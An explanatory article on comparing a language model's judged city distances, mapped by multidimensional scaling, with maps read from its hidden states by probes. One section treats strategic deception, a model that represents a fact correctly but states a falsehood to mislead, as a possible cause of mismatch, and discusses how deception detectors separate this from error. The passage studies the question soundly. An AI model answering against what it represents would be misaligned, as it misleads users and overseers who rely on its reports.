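# When a language model's judgements and its internal representations disagree about the world

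## Two ways to find out how a model takes the world to be

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers have two sources of evidence about how a model takes the world to be. They can ask it questions, or they can record the numbers it computes while it reads and look for the same information in them. The two sources sometimes disagree, and researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy dispute what a disagreement shows.

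We can map where a language model places cities in two ways. One way is to ask it for the distance between every pair of cities on a list, then draw the map that best fits its answers. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, drew a similar map using distances they derived from a model's output. The other way is to give the model only the cities' names, record its internal activations at each name, and work out a map from those. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* with nearly 40,000 place names from around the world. The two maps may put the same city in different places, even if they come from the same model.

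### What happens between the question and the answer

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token. Tokens are pieces of text, most of them whole words or fragments of words, and developers fix the full list before training. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces an answer such as "880 kilometres" one token at a time. Because the picking usually involves some chance, asking the same question again can produce a different distance.

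A language model makes its predictions in layers, a stack of processing steps. It splits the text into tokens, gives each token an initial vector (a list of numbers), and then updates those vectors layer by layer (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*). A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the model has computed for a piece of text at one layer. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark examined, each hidden state holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

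Within a layer, attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of earlier tokens but not later ones. The vector at the first token of "Buenos Aires" therefore cannot draw on the second word, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark recorded hidden states at the last token of each name. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) gives a simple picture in which a question passes through a few dozen layers, and the state at its final position changes at every layer until the model produces an answer. The readout is the computation that turns an internal representation into an answer.

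A model therefore has many hidden states for Rome. It has one at every layer, and the set differs depending on whether "Rome" appears in a recipe or in a question about distances. Anyone who draws a map from hidden states has to choose which ones to use.

Training sets the numbers, called weights, that govern these updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large and varied dataset to produce a base model. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are fairly common in its training data. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) notes that they often then add a round of training on human feedback, which rewards the outputs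 that people prefer.

Researchers have to prompt base models and instruction-tuned models differently. Bhandari and colleagues gave their base models an unfinished sentence to complete, such as one beginning "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are". They told Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model built from one of those base models, to provide the coordinates. Tuning can also make answers weaker evidence of what a model represents internally. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that training on human feedback produces responses that follow safety rules but may not accurately reflect a model's internal representations. Safety rules rarely cover facts such as the distance to Madrid, but the training acts on outputs, and it could in principle change how a model answers while leaving much of its internal organization as it was after pretraining.

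### Reading a hidden state

A hidden state is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. To find a property such as latitude there, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that reads that one property from hidden states. The usual kind multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

The probe is deliberately simple. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), which compares the maps that models draw of a pictured scene with maps that probes read from hidden states, explains that if such a simple probe can recover a quantity, the hidden states make that quantity available, whether or not the model uses it. The model produces its own answers, but a probe's reading comes from a tool that researchers trained on the true coordinates of other cities, and the model may never compute anything like it when answering.

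Researchers can also measure directly, without a probe, how far apart the hidden states of two items lie. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's choices about which words go together with the similarities among its hidden states for those words.

### Why a table of distances is a geometry

A distance matrix is a table giving the distance between every pair of items. The entries constrain one another. If Paris is 880 km from Berlin and 1,110 km from Rome, then Berlin and Rome must be between 230 and 1,990 km apart. With four cities on a flat map, five of the six distances leave only two possible values for the sixth. The constraint tightens quickly as the list grows. Fifty cities make 1,225 pairs, but 97 numbers determine the whole arrangement. That is two coordinates for each city, minus three because sliding or turning the map changes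 no distance. Researchers call an arrangement fixed by its distances in this way a geometry. Multidimensional scaling, a method from psychology, recovers the arrangement from the table.

This is the reason to compare maps rather than single answers. Suppose a model gives the following answers about four cities (the answers are invented and the actual distances are rounded).

| Pair | Actual distance (km) | Model's answer (km) |
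|---|---|---|
| Paris–Berlin | 880 | 880 |
| Paris–Rome | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| Berlin–Rome | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Paris–Madrid | 1,050 | 970 |
| Berlin–Madrid | 1,870 | 1,720 |
| Rome–Madrid | 1,360 | 1,120 |

Three answers are right and three are wrong, by 80, 150 and 240 km. The errors have no obvious pattern when the answers are marked one at a time, but on a map one mistake explains all three. The answers are exactly what one would expect if Madrid lay about 250 km east of its true position. Other mistakes would distort the map differently. A model that mixed up miles and kilometres throughout would produce a map of the right shape but the wrong size, and one that squeezed the continent from east to west would get Berlin–Rome nearly right and Berlin–Madrid badly wrong.

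*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) uses geography for a related reason. Tests of language models tended to check local relations, where the truth is easy to obtain, but in geography the truth about how all the places are arranged is also available.

A geometry also makes it possible to compare things that have nothing else in common. The hidden state for Madrid does not resemble a city, but one can check whether it is farther from the hidden state for Berlin than from the one for Rome, as the city of Madrid is farther from Berlin than from Rome. The psychologists Shepard and Chipman proposed this kind of comparison in 1970. They called a match between two sets of relations, rather than between the items themselves, a second-order isomorphism. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) traces the present practice of comparing geometries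 back to them.

Neuroscientists have taken up the same idea. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines the geometry of a representation as the set of all pairwise distances among the response patterns that a set of stimuli evokes. Rotating all the patterns together leaves these distances unchanged, so the geometry does not depend on what any particular neuron, or any particular number in a hidden state, encodes. Because only the distances matter, a two-dimensional map can be compared with hidden states that are each a list of 8,192 numbers. A model's behavioural geometry is the arrangement of items derived from its answers alone, and its internal geometry is the arrangement of the same items derived from its hidden states.

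### People from the outside, models from both sides

Psychologists who map a person's concepts have had to rely almost entirely on behaviour. They can't directly observe what a speaker means by "dog", so they ask people how alike or how far apart things are, and infer the arrangement of concepts that would explain these similarity judgements. Brain scanners and electrodes supply some internal evidence, and Kriegeskorte and Wei review a large body of work that compares geometries recorded from brains. But electrodes reach only a tiny share of the neurons, and a scanner pools the activity of a great many neurons into each measurement.

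Researchers are in a far better position with some language models because, as Schiekiera and colleagues observe, they can examine both behaviour and internal representations. They can record every number at every layer without error, run the same sentence again, or change one word and see which numbers change. But this requires access to the model's weights. Developers release some models as open-weight, which anyone can download, and offer others only through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Ku and colleagues remark that researchers studying the second kind are in the same position as psychologists before modern neuroscience.

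This restriction applies to the strongest models. Dan could collect answers and drawn maps from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but had to use two much smaller open Qwen models to record hidden states. Most evidence that includes both maps therefore comes from models much less capable than the best available.

### Four explanations of a disagreement

Suppose a model's behavioural map puts Madrid 250 km too far east, as in the table, while its internal map puts Madrid in the right place. There are four possible explanations, and they predict different results from further experiments.

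The disagreement may come from measurement error. Random token sampling makes the model's answers vary, and a probe trained on too few cities, or on the wrong layer, can misplace cities. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or change with no consistent pattern as researchers repeat the questions, add cities and record from other parts of the network.

The disagreement may also come from a poorly chosen question. Elicitation is the task, wording and answer format that a researcher uses to draw out a judgement. A model that does badly at giving distances in kilometres might do well at choosing the nearer of two cities, which would be an example of what Ku and colleagues call the difference between competence and performance. If the question is at fault, the behavioural map should change with the wording, while an internal map that researchers recorded from bare city names should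 stay the same, and the two should agree under some wordings.

Dishonesty is a much stronger claim, because it means that the model represents Madrid's location correctly but gives a wrong one in order to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome, which excludes mistakes. If the model is being dishonest, its false answers should depend on what it could gain from them, and should stop when a false belief about Madrid would serve no purpose.

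The last possibility is that the model answers distance questions with one computation and represents city names with another, so no single belief lies behind both maps. Smolin and Wilder (2026) state in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that if there were a single belief, one hidden quantity inferred from some of a model's answers should be enough to predict its answers to questions worded quite differently. Without such a quantity, each task could produce its own stable map, and neither repetition nor better wording would make the maps agree.

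More than one of these explanations can be true, and some are hard to tell apart. Answers would vary with the task if some tasks fail to elicit what the model believes, but also if the model has no single belief. The two explanations differ on whether any way of asking is the right one. Agreement with the internal map can't settle that by itself, because it is also unclear whether the map should count as what the model believes.

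Confidence helps to separate some of the cases. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorts disagreements over true and false statements into three kinds. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe's reading is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the answers and the probe each do better on different questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues note that this last pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. If a model confidently misplaced Madrid while a probe confidently located it correctly, the model could be lying, but the answer and the probe's reading could equally come from two separate computations.

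Smith and colleagues raise a further difficulty with dishonesty. A prompt that seems to induce a lie may have changed what the model takes to be true in that conversation, or the model may be playing a part. For example, if the question follows text from a novel in which Madrid is a seaport, an answer that puts the city 250 km nearer the Mediterranean than it really is would be consistent with the novel, though false about Spain.

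## How psychologists build a map from judgements

A behavioural map that puts Madrid in the wrong place needs explaining only if the error comes from the model's answers rather than from the procedure that turned them into a map. Psychologists developed this procedure, multidimensional scaling (MDS), to study people, and they found several ways it can produce misleading maps.

### Collecting the judgements

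The most direct approach is to show someone every pair of items and ask them to rate how similar the two are, say from 1 (very different) to 9 (very similar). *Cheaper Spaces* (Moullec and Douven, 2024) describes some alternatives. Researchers can count how often people mistake one item for another, or they can use the spatial arrangement method, in which people place more similar items closer together on a flat surface. Arranging items is quicker than rating pairs, but a flat surface lets people express only two dimensions of similarity.

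Rating is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Filling the whole table for a hundred items takes around 10,000 judgements (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022, *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*). *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, which make 64,620 pairs. The models rated every pair, but most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

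### From distances to coordinates

*Multidimensional Scaling* (Torgerson, 1952) set out an early method that psychologists now call classical MDS. Suppose someone judges that Aston is 3 km from Barton, Barton is 4 km from Carlton, and Aston is 5 km from Carlton. We want coordinates for the three towns that reproduce these distances.

It helps to work backwards. If we already had the coordinates, and $x_i$ stood for those of town $i$, Pythagoras' theorem would give the squared distance between any two towns as

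$$d_{ij}^2 = |x_i|^2 + |x_j|^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j$$

The first two terms are the towns' squared distances from the origin of the map. The last contains their scalar product, which we get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A full table of scalar products determines the coordinates, except that the map can still be rotated or flipped, so we need to remove the first two terms. To do that, we have to choose an origin, because sliding the whole map changes none of the distances. *Multidimensional Scaling* (Abdi, 2022) uses the average position of all the items.

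The calculation has three steps. First, square every distance. Second, take each squared distance, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add back the average of the whole table, and multiply by −½. Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, derive this step, which statisticians call double-centring, and write the resulting table of scalar products as

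$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, J D^{(2)} J$$

Here $D^{(2)}$ is the table of squared distances and $J$ is a matrix that subtracts averages. For Aston and Carlton, the squared distance is 25, the averages of their rows are 11.33 and 13.67, and the overall average is 11.11. Their entry is −½ × (25 − 11.33 − 13.67 + 11.11) = −5.56. The whole table looks like this.

| | Aston | Barton | Carlton |
|---|---|---|---|
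| Aston | 5.78 | −0.22 | −5.56 |
| Barton | −0.22 | 2.78 | −2.56 |
| Carlton | −5.56 | −2.56 | 8.11 |

The numbers on the diagonal are the towns' squared distances from the centre of the map. Aston, for example, is √5.78 ≈ 2.4 km from the centre.

The third step is to find the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each town, that the table multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the towns' coordinates along one axis. The eigenvalues here are 12.96, 3.70 and 0. Only two are positive, so the map needs only two dimensions. Aston is at (2.15, −1.07), Barton at (0.66, 1.53) and Carlton at (−2.81, −0.46), and the distances between these points are 3, 4 and 5. The towns form a triangle with a right angle at Barton, even though none of the questions were about angles.

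### Distances that fit no map

Now suppose the person says that Aston is 8 km from Carlton and doesn't change the other answers. The route through Barton is only 7 km, so the direct route is longer than the detour. This violates the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined.

The violation makes Barton's diagonal entry −1.56. That entry should be Barton's squared distance from the centre, which cannot be negative for a real point. The eigenvalues become 32.12, −2.45 and 0, and the negative one yields no coordinates because it has no real square root.

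Groenen and Borg remark that real judgements almost never fit a map exactly. The usual remedy is to keep the largest positive eigenvalues and discard the rest, which leaves one axis in this example. It puts the three towns in a line, with 3.59 km from Aston to Barton and 4.41 km from Barton to Carlton, which adds up to the 8 km the person gave for the whole distance. Nobody could tell from looking at this map that the person's answers contradicted one another, so researchers have to report how well a map fits, or at least how large the discarded eigenvalues were.

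Whether 3, 4 and 8 contradict each other depends on whether we know where zero is. Torgerson's procedure began with comparative distances, which are distances minus an unknown constant, because researchers cannot tell from the judgements where zero is. They have to estimate the constant and add it back. Adding 1 to each of the three numbers gives 4, 5 and 9, which fit on a line, and adding 2 gives 5, 6 and 10, which make an ordinary triangle. Adding a constant is reasonable for ratings of dissimilarity, where nobody knows what a rating of zero would mean, but not for kilometres, so someone who gives these three answers in kilometres has made a mistake.

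### Using only the order of the answers

Someone who rates one pair of rocks 8 and another pair 4 probably does not mean that the first pair is exactly twice as similar. In *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962), Shepard described a computer program that does not rely on the size of such numbers. It assumes only that the judgements consistently rise or consistently fall as distance increases, by some unknown rule, and reconstructs the arrangement of the items from that. Two years later, in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, Kruskal complained that most approaches had not made clear how distances and judgements should correspond, and he supplied a definite measure of fit. The resulting method is called non-metric MDS.

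The program starts with a trial arrangement of points and measures the distances $d_{ij}$ between them. It then finds a set of target distances $\hat d_{ij}$ that are as close as possible to the measured ones but have the same order as the judgements. Kruskal's measure, stress, is the remaining mismatch:

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (\hat d_{ij} - d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

The program moves the points a little to reduce the stress, works out new targets, and repeats until the stress stops falling. Stress is zero when the order of the distances on the map matches the order of the judgements.

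Researchers can also calculate stress using the judgements themselves as targets, rather than only their order. For the contradictory towns, sharing out the extra kilometre equally gives a line with distances of 3.33, 4.33 and 7.67 km and a stress of 0.06. If only the order matters, a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 km fits with a stress of zero, because its distances are in the same order as the judged distances of 3, 4 and 8 km.

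So the order of three distances reveals little about where three towns are. With fifty towns, there are so many distances to rank that hardly any point can move far without changing the order. Even then, the order doesn't determine the size of the map. Non-metric MDS therefore wouldn't detect the error if a model mixed up miles and kilometres throughout, or underestimated all long distances by a consistent rule.

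Non-metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) uses only the order of the ratings, which is usually an advantage because respondents use scales differently. Sanders and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave too many low ratings, so they wrote a second prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale. This changed the ratings but mostly preserved their order, and non-metric MDS produced nearly identical maps from both sets of ratings.

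The program can stop at an arrangement that no small move improves, even when a better one exists. Groenen and Borg report that this happens often when the map has few dimensions, so careful users run the program from many starting positions. They also warn about data with almost no variation. If a respondent gives every pair the same rating, MDS in two dimensions arranges the items in concentric circles, which someone who did not check the ratings could easily mistake for a real pattern in the judgements.

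### How many dimensions

Extra dimensions can only improve the fit, and with enough of them almost any table fits well, so researchers have to decide how many to use. Two are enough for a map of towns, but for most concepts nobody knows the right number in advance.

Abdi works through an experiment in which 26 wine experts sorted 18 wines into three groups by smell alone, from dark glasses under red light. The distance between two wines was the number of experts who put them in different groups. The first dimension accounted for 33% of the variation in the distances and separated red wines from the others. The second accounted for 12% and separated white from rosé. A common rule is to keep every dimension whose eigenvalue is above average, which would have given four. Abdi plotted only the first two, which are easy to interpret but leave out more than half of the variation.

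A map with too few dimensions can make a respondent seem to lack information that it has. Sanders and colleagues first made an eight-dimensional map from GPT-4o's ratings, to match an earlier one from human ratings, and found only a weak correlation (0.32) with the human dimension that separates red rocks from green ones. When they used ten dimensions, the correlation rose to 0.80, which showed that the model's ratings had reflected the difference all along.

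### Asking which of two is closer

People who struggle to put a number on a distance can often say which of two distances is shorter. Torgerson developed the method of triads, which uses judgements about three items at a time. A typical question is whether Paris is closer to Berlin or to Rome.

More recent methods, which computer scientists call ordinal embedding, go directly from such triplets to a map. They look for coordinates that agree with as many answers as possible. Since people contradict themselves, many versions treat each answer as a matter of chance. In one that van der Maaten and Weinberger proposed in 2012, the probability that a respondent says item $a$ is closer to $b$ than to $c$ is

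$$P = \frac{e^{-d_{ab}^2}}{e^{-d_{ab}^2} + e^{-d_{ac}^2}}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equally far from $a$, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as $c$ moves away. The program chooses the coordinates that make the answers most likely. Answers about nearly equal distances therefore have little effect on the map, while a wrong answer about an easy case has a large effect.

Fifty cities allow 58,800 different triplets, but researchers usually ask about only a small fraction of them because the answers overlap a great deal. The format suits respondents that are bad with numbers, but like every method that uses only order, it can't detect an error of scale.

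### Relations can match when things do not

A good map of someone's judgements does not show that the person has anything like a map in their head. Shepard and Chipman illustrated their idea of a second-order isomorphism with an experiment on the shapes of American states. They gave people the names of 15 states and asked them to rank all 105 pairs by how similar their shapes were. The same people then ranked the pairs again while looking at outlines of the states. The two rankings agreed closely, and so did the maps that Shepard and Chipman made from them.

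People who had only the names must have relied on something they remembered about the shapes. The agreement shows that relations among these memories matched relations among the outlines. It doesn't show that any memory resembled the outline it represented, since a person can know that Colorado is rectangular without having anything rectangular in their head.

Shepard's experiments on people imagining an object turning have a similar limit. Reaction times showed that an internal representation changes as people imagine the turn, and that its intermediate states correspond to intermediate orientations of the object. Geoffrey Hinton stressed, and Shepard recognised, that this doesn't show the representation is laid out in space the way the object is.

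Judgements also leave open whether the respondent represents positions at all. A respondent who had memorised a table of road distances, and looked up one entry for each question, would produce an excellent map of Europe without having represented any city's position. The same map could come from stored coordinates or a mental picture. Distinguishing these possibilities requires another kind of evidence, such as how the respondent deals with cities that are not in the table.

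### Tversky's objection

Every distance obeys three rules. An item's distance from itself is zero, the distance from *a* to *b* is the same as from *b* to *a*, and the triangle inequality holds. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity judgements break all three, so it may be a mistake to treat them as distances.

Tversky's best-known example shows that judgements of similarity can be asymmetric. People judged North Korea to be more similar to "Red China", as Americans then called the People's Republic, than Red China was to North Korea. Likewise, an ellipse is more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky argued that we compare the less prominent thing to the more prominent one, which is why we say that a son resembles his father and rarely the reverse.

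Tversky adapted an example from William James to challenge the triangle inequality. Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. He admitted that such cases do not strictly refute the inequality, since it concerns sums of distances and most ratings have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to every distance can therefore remove the violation, as the example of the three towns showed.

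Symmetry is harder to defend, and the data behind one of the classic successes of MDS violated it by a large margin. In 1957 Rothkopf played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people who did not know the code, and asked whether the two signals were the same. In the results that Groenen and Borg reprint, people called B and D the same 31% of the time in one order and 62% in the other. When people compared a signal with itself, they called the pair the same 92% of the time for A but only 84% for B. MDS leaves out these self-comparisons and averages the two orders. It still produces a sensible map, in which one direction corresponds to the length of a signal and another to its mixture of short and long beeps.

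Tversky proposed to replace distances with features. In the contrast model, each item is a set of features, and the similarity of *a* to *b* depends on what they share and what each has alone:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. To take invented numbers, suppose the two countries' shared features count for 5, North Korea's own features for 1 and China's for 4. Suppose also that people attend mainly to the country they hear first, so that $\theta$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8, or 3.4, and China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2, or 1.6. The asymmetry disappears if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, or if the two countries' own features are equally prominent.

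Tversky also held that people make these feature lists when a question arises, by selecting the few features that seem relevant from the many things they know about a country. If so, a map made from similarity judgements describes the features people selected for that task, and a different question about the same countries could produce a different map even if nobody's knowledge had changed.

### Keeping the map

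Defenders of geometric models replied that the distances may be symmetric even if the answers are not. An answer could reflect both a symmetric similarity and a bias towards or against an item that depends on whether it comes first or second. For example, people might give high similarity ratings whenever China comes second, because it is a familiar standard of comparison. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that such biases account for many reported asymmetries.

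The Morse data can test this reply. If each signal has only a fixed bias for each position, and order makes no difference to how often people confuse B with C or C with D, then it must make no difference for B and D either. People confused B and C 37% of the time in one order and 38% in the other, and C and D 17% of the time in both. But the rates for B and D differed by 31 percentage points between the two orders. A simple bias can't explain the results for these three signals, though it may still explain the judgements about countries.

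A more modest option is to split the data into two parts. The map is built from the average of the two orders, which is 46.5% for B and D. An arrow drawn on the map shows how far each order falls above or below that average, which is 15.5 points for this pair. Groenen and Borg describe such models as statistical tools that are useful for finding trends in the asymmetries but don't explain how a person comes to give asymmetric answers.

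The reply to the example of Jamaica and Russia is different. People's attention can shift between questions. Imagine a map with geography on one axis and politics on the other, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 9) and Russia at (10, 10). Someone who compares Jamaica with Cuba only on geography finds a distance of 1. If the same person compares Cuba with Russia only on politics, that distance is also 1. But Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart on either axis. All three judgements follow from the same map, and the triangle inequality fails only because the person weighted the axes differently for each question. Such shifts are less likely when the question says what to compare, such as distance in kilometres or similarity of shape.

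Attention can also differ between people. Individual-differences scaling, often known by the name of the computer program INDSCAL, gives everyone the same arrangement of items but lets each person $k$ stretch or shrink its axes:

$$d_{ij}^{(k)} = \sqrt{\sum_s w_{ks}^2\,(g_{is} - g_{js})^2}$$

Here $g_{is}$ is the position of item $i$ on axis $s$ of the common map, and $w_{ks}$ is the weight that person $k$ gives to that axis. The model became very popular, partly because market researchers hoped the weights would reveal which qualities of a product mattered most to customers. Groenen and Borg explain why the weights disappointed these researchers. The size of the weights depends on the arbitrary scaling of the common map, so one can compare different people's weights on the same axis but not one person's weights on different axes. The weights also vary a lot from person to person, yet they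 often explain little more than equal weights would.

The idea behind the model still matters for comparing any two maps. Sanders and colleagues point out that people and models may rely on the same dimensions but weight them differently. Their tables of similarities can then correlate poorly even though each dimension matches well. A low correlation between a model's answers and its activations could have the same cause.

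### When people get geography wrong

Judgements about real places have correct answers, so psychologists can study errors in them directly. In 1978 Stevens and Coupe asked students in San Diego for the direction from their city to Reno, Nevada. Most said north-east. Reno is north-west of San Diego, more than two degrees of longitude further west, because the coast of California slants sharply to the east as it runs south.

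Stevens and Coupe attributed the error to how people organise what they know. The students knew that San Diego is in California, that Reno is in Nevada and that Nevada is east of California. They did not know directly how the two cities lie relative to each other, so they inferred it from the states. To test this, Stevens and Coupe had people learn invented maps with towns in two regions. People made more errors about the towns' relative positions when these conflicted with the relative positions of the regions than when the map had no border.

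A map drawn from the students' answers would put Reno too far east. On this account, though, the students had stored no position for Reno relative to San Diego. They worked out an answer when asked, from true premises and with a rule that usually works. The map's error is therefore not evidence that they had stored Reno in the wrong place, and still less that they were lying.

The San Diego result alone doesn't rule out a warped mental map that places Reno too far east. Asymmetric distance estimates are stronger evidence that people work something out as they answer, because on any single map, warped or not, the distance between two places is the same in both directions. In 1980, Sadalla, Burroughs and Staplin found that students judged the distance from an ordinary place to a well-known landmark to be shorter than the distance back.

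Imagined viewpoints have a similar effect. In 1982, Holyoak and Mah asked people to judge distances between American cities while imagining that they were on either the Pacific or the Atlantic coast. Each group gave relatively larger distances between cities on its imagined side of the country. A sentence of instructions probably didn't change what either group remembered about the United States, but a map drawn from the Pacific group's answers would have placed San Francisco and Salt Lake City farther apart than one drawn from the Atlantic group's.

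## How a map is read from activations and compared with the judged one

A map made from hidden states avoids some of these problems, because researchers don't have to ask the model anything. They still have to choose a layer and the text around each name, and turn thousands of numbers into a position. They can do this by measuring distances between the hidden states directly or by training a probe to read coordinates from them, two methods with nearly opposite weaknesses.

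### Measuring distances between hidden states

The direct route treats each hidden state as a point. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions:

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{|h_i|\,|h_j|}$$

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Computing this distance for every pair of vectors fills a distance matrix without using any true coordinates, and multidimensional scaling (MDS) can then draw a map from the matrix.

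Cosines of raw hidden states are hard to use because the vectors point in similar directions. In the small model GPT-2, Liétard and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.90 between cities in the same country and 0.89 between cities in different countries. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the averages were 0.51 and 0.24.

The usual remedy is to subtract the average vector before computing cosines. Suppose the average over all the cities on a list is (10, 0), and two of the cities are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, almost entirely because they share the first coordinate, 10. After subtraction they are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1. Schiekiera and colleagues subtract a separate average for each layer and each kind of surrounding text. Euclidean distances don't need this step, because subtracting the same vector from two points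 doesn't change the distance between them.

Mean-centring doesn't determine which differences between hidden states should count. The hidden state for Madrid may reflect that it is a capital, that it is in Spain and that it is famous, and a direct distance combines all of these. Madrid's hidden state could therefore be close to Rome's for reasons unrelated to how far apart the cities are.

The measured structure of a map can depend heavily on how many dimensions are kept. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) averaged a Llama model's hidden states over sentences about where objects stand. They added the average for "above" to the average for "left" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and left". The cosine similarity was 0.41, but it rose above 0.99 when they kept only the few directions along which the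 vectors varied most. High cosines are more likely with fewer dimensions, so the second figure somewhat overstates how well the vectors add, but both figures describe the same hidden states.

If a model's answers in kilometres match the raw distances between its activations poorly, the reason may be that the question was only about physical distance, while the raw distances reflect every way the activations differ.

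*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) looks for geography in another way, without training a coordinate probe. It uses Moran's I, a standard statistic in geography, to test whether nearby places have similar values for each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Some of the numbers varied with location. However, the prompts gave each Italian town's province and each American town's state, so prompts for neighbouring towns often shared words, which could also make their values similar.

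### Training a probe on the true map

The other route starts from places whose coordinates are known. Let each row of $A$ be the hidden state for one place, and each row of $Y$ its true latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

and finds them in one step:

$$\hat W = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

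The first term is the squared error on the training places. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training set. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by checking which value works best on training places temporarily set aside. Multiplying a new place's hidden state by $\hat W$ then gives its predicted position.

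Because a linear probe is fitted to the true map, $Y$, it can undo any uniform stretching, rotation or slant in the model's hidden states. For example, if the hidden states squeeze Europe to half its width from east to west, the probe learns to double the weights for longitude, and its map comes out the right shape. The published map doesn't show that the probe made this correction.

The probe can also correct errors that are not uniform. For example, a model might put all of Spain 250 km too far east, while its hidden states mark Spanish cities with a direction meaning roughly "in Spain". If the probe is trained on the true coordinates of Seville, Valencia and Zaragoza, it learns to associate that direction with Spain's true position. It then puts Madrid in the right place even if Madrid was not in the training set.

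A coordinate probe is therefore biased towards the true locations, and cannot by itself show the model's own distortions. In the introduction's example, the model's answers misplaced Madrid but its internal map did not. If that internal map came from a coordinate probe, the same disagreement could appear even if the model had only one map and that map was distorted.

Probe maps also tend to be distorted in the opposite direction, coming out too small. When a probe has little information about a place's position, it keeps squared error low by predicting a point near the middle of the training places. If a well-calibrated probe explains 36% of the variation in position, its predictions have only about 60% of the true spread. This shrinkage comes from the regression, but a model that underestimated long distances would produce a similarly shrunken map.

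### Space and time in Llama-2

Earlier attempts to read geography from language models had modest results. The linear probes of Liétard and colleagues were typically off by 2,500 to 5,000 km, so they could identify the continent but not much more. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the largest model in that study had 345 million parameters, while the largest Llama-2 has about two hundred times as many.

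They trained probes on three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and on the smaller Pythia models. Besides places around the world, they used about 30,000 places in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. Three more datasets covered time: the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of *New York Times* headlines.

Each probe's score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true coordinates that its predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. On places around the world that were not in the probe's training data, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 for the largest. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Using a small neural network as the probe raised the largest model's score only to 0.93, so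 a weighted sum of the activations predicts the coordinates nearly as well.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If a model represented only which country a place was in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they held out one country at a time. They measured each place's error as the fraction of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. Holding out countries raised the largest model's average error from 0.07 to 0.16.

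The probe usually put a country held out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned the arrangement and that the probe memorises how to convert it to human coordinates. They conceded that the result would be much the same if the model represented which larger region, such as a continent, each country belongs to.

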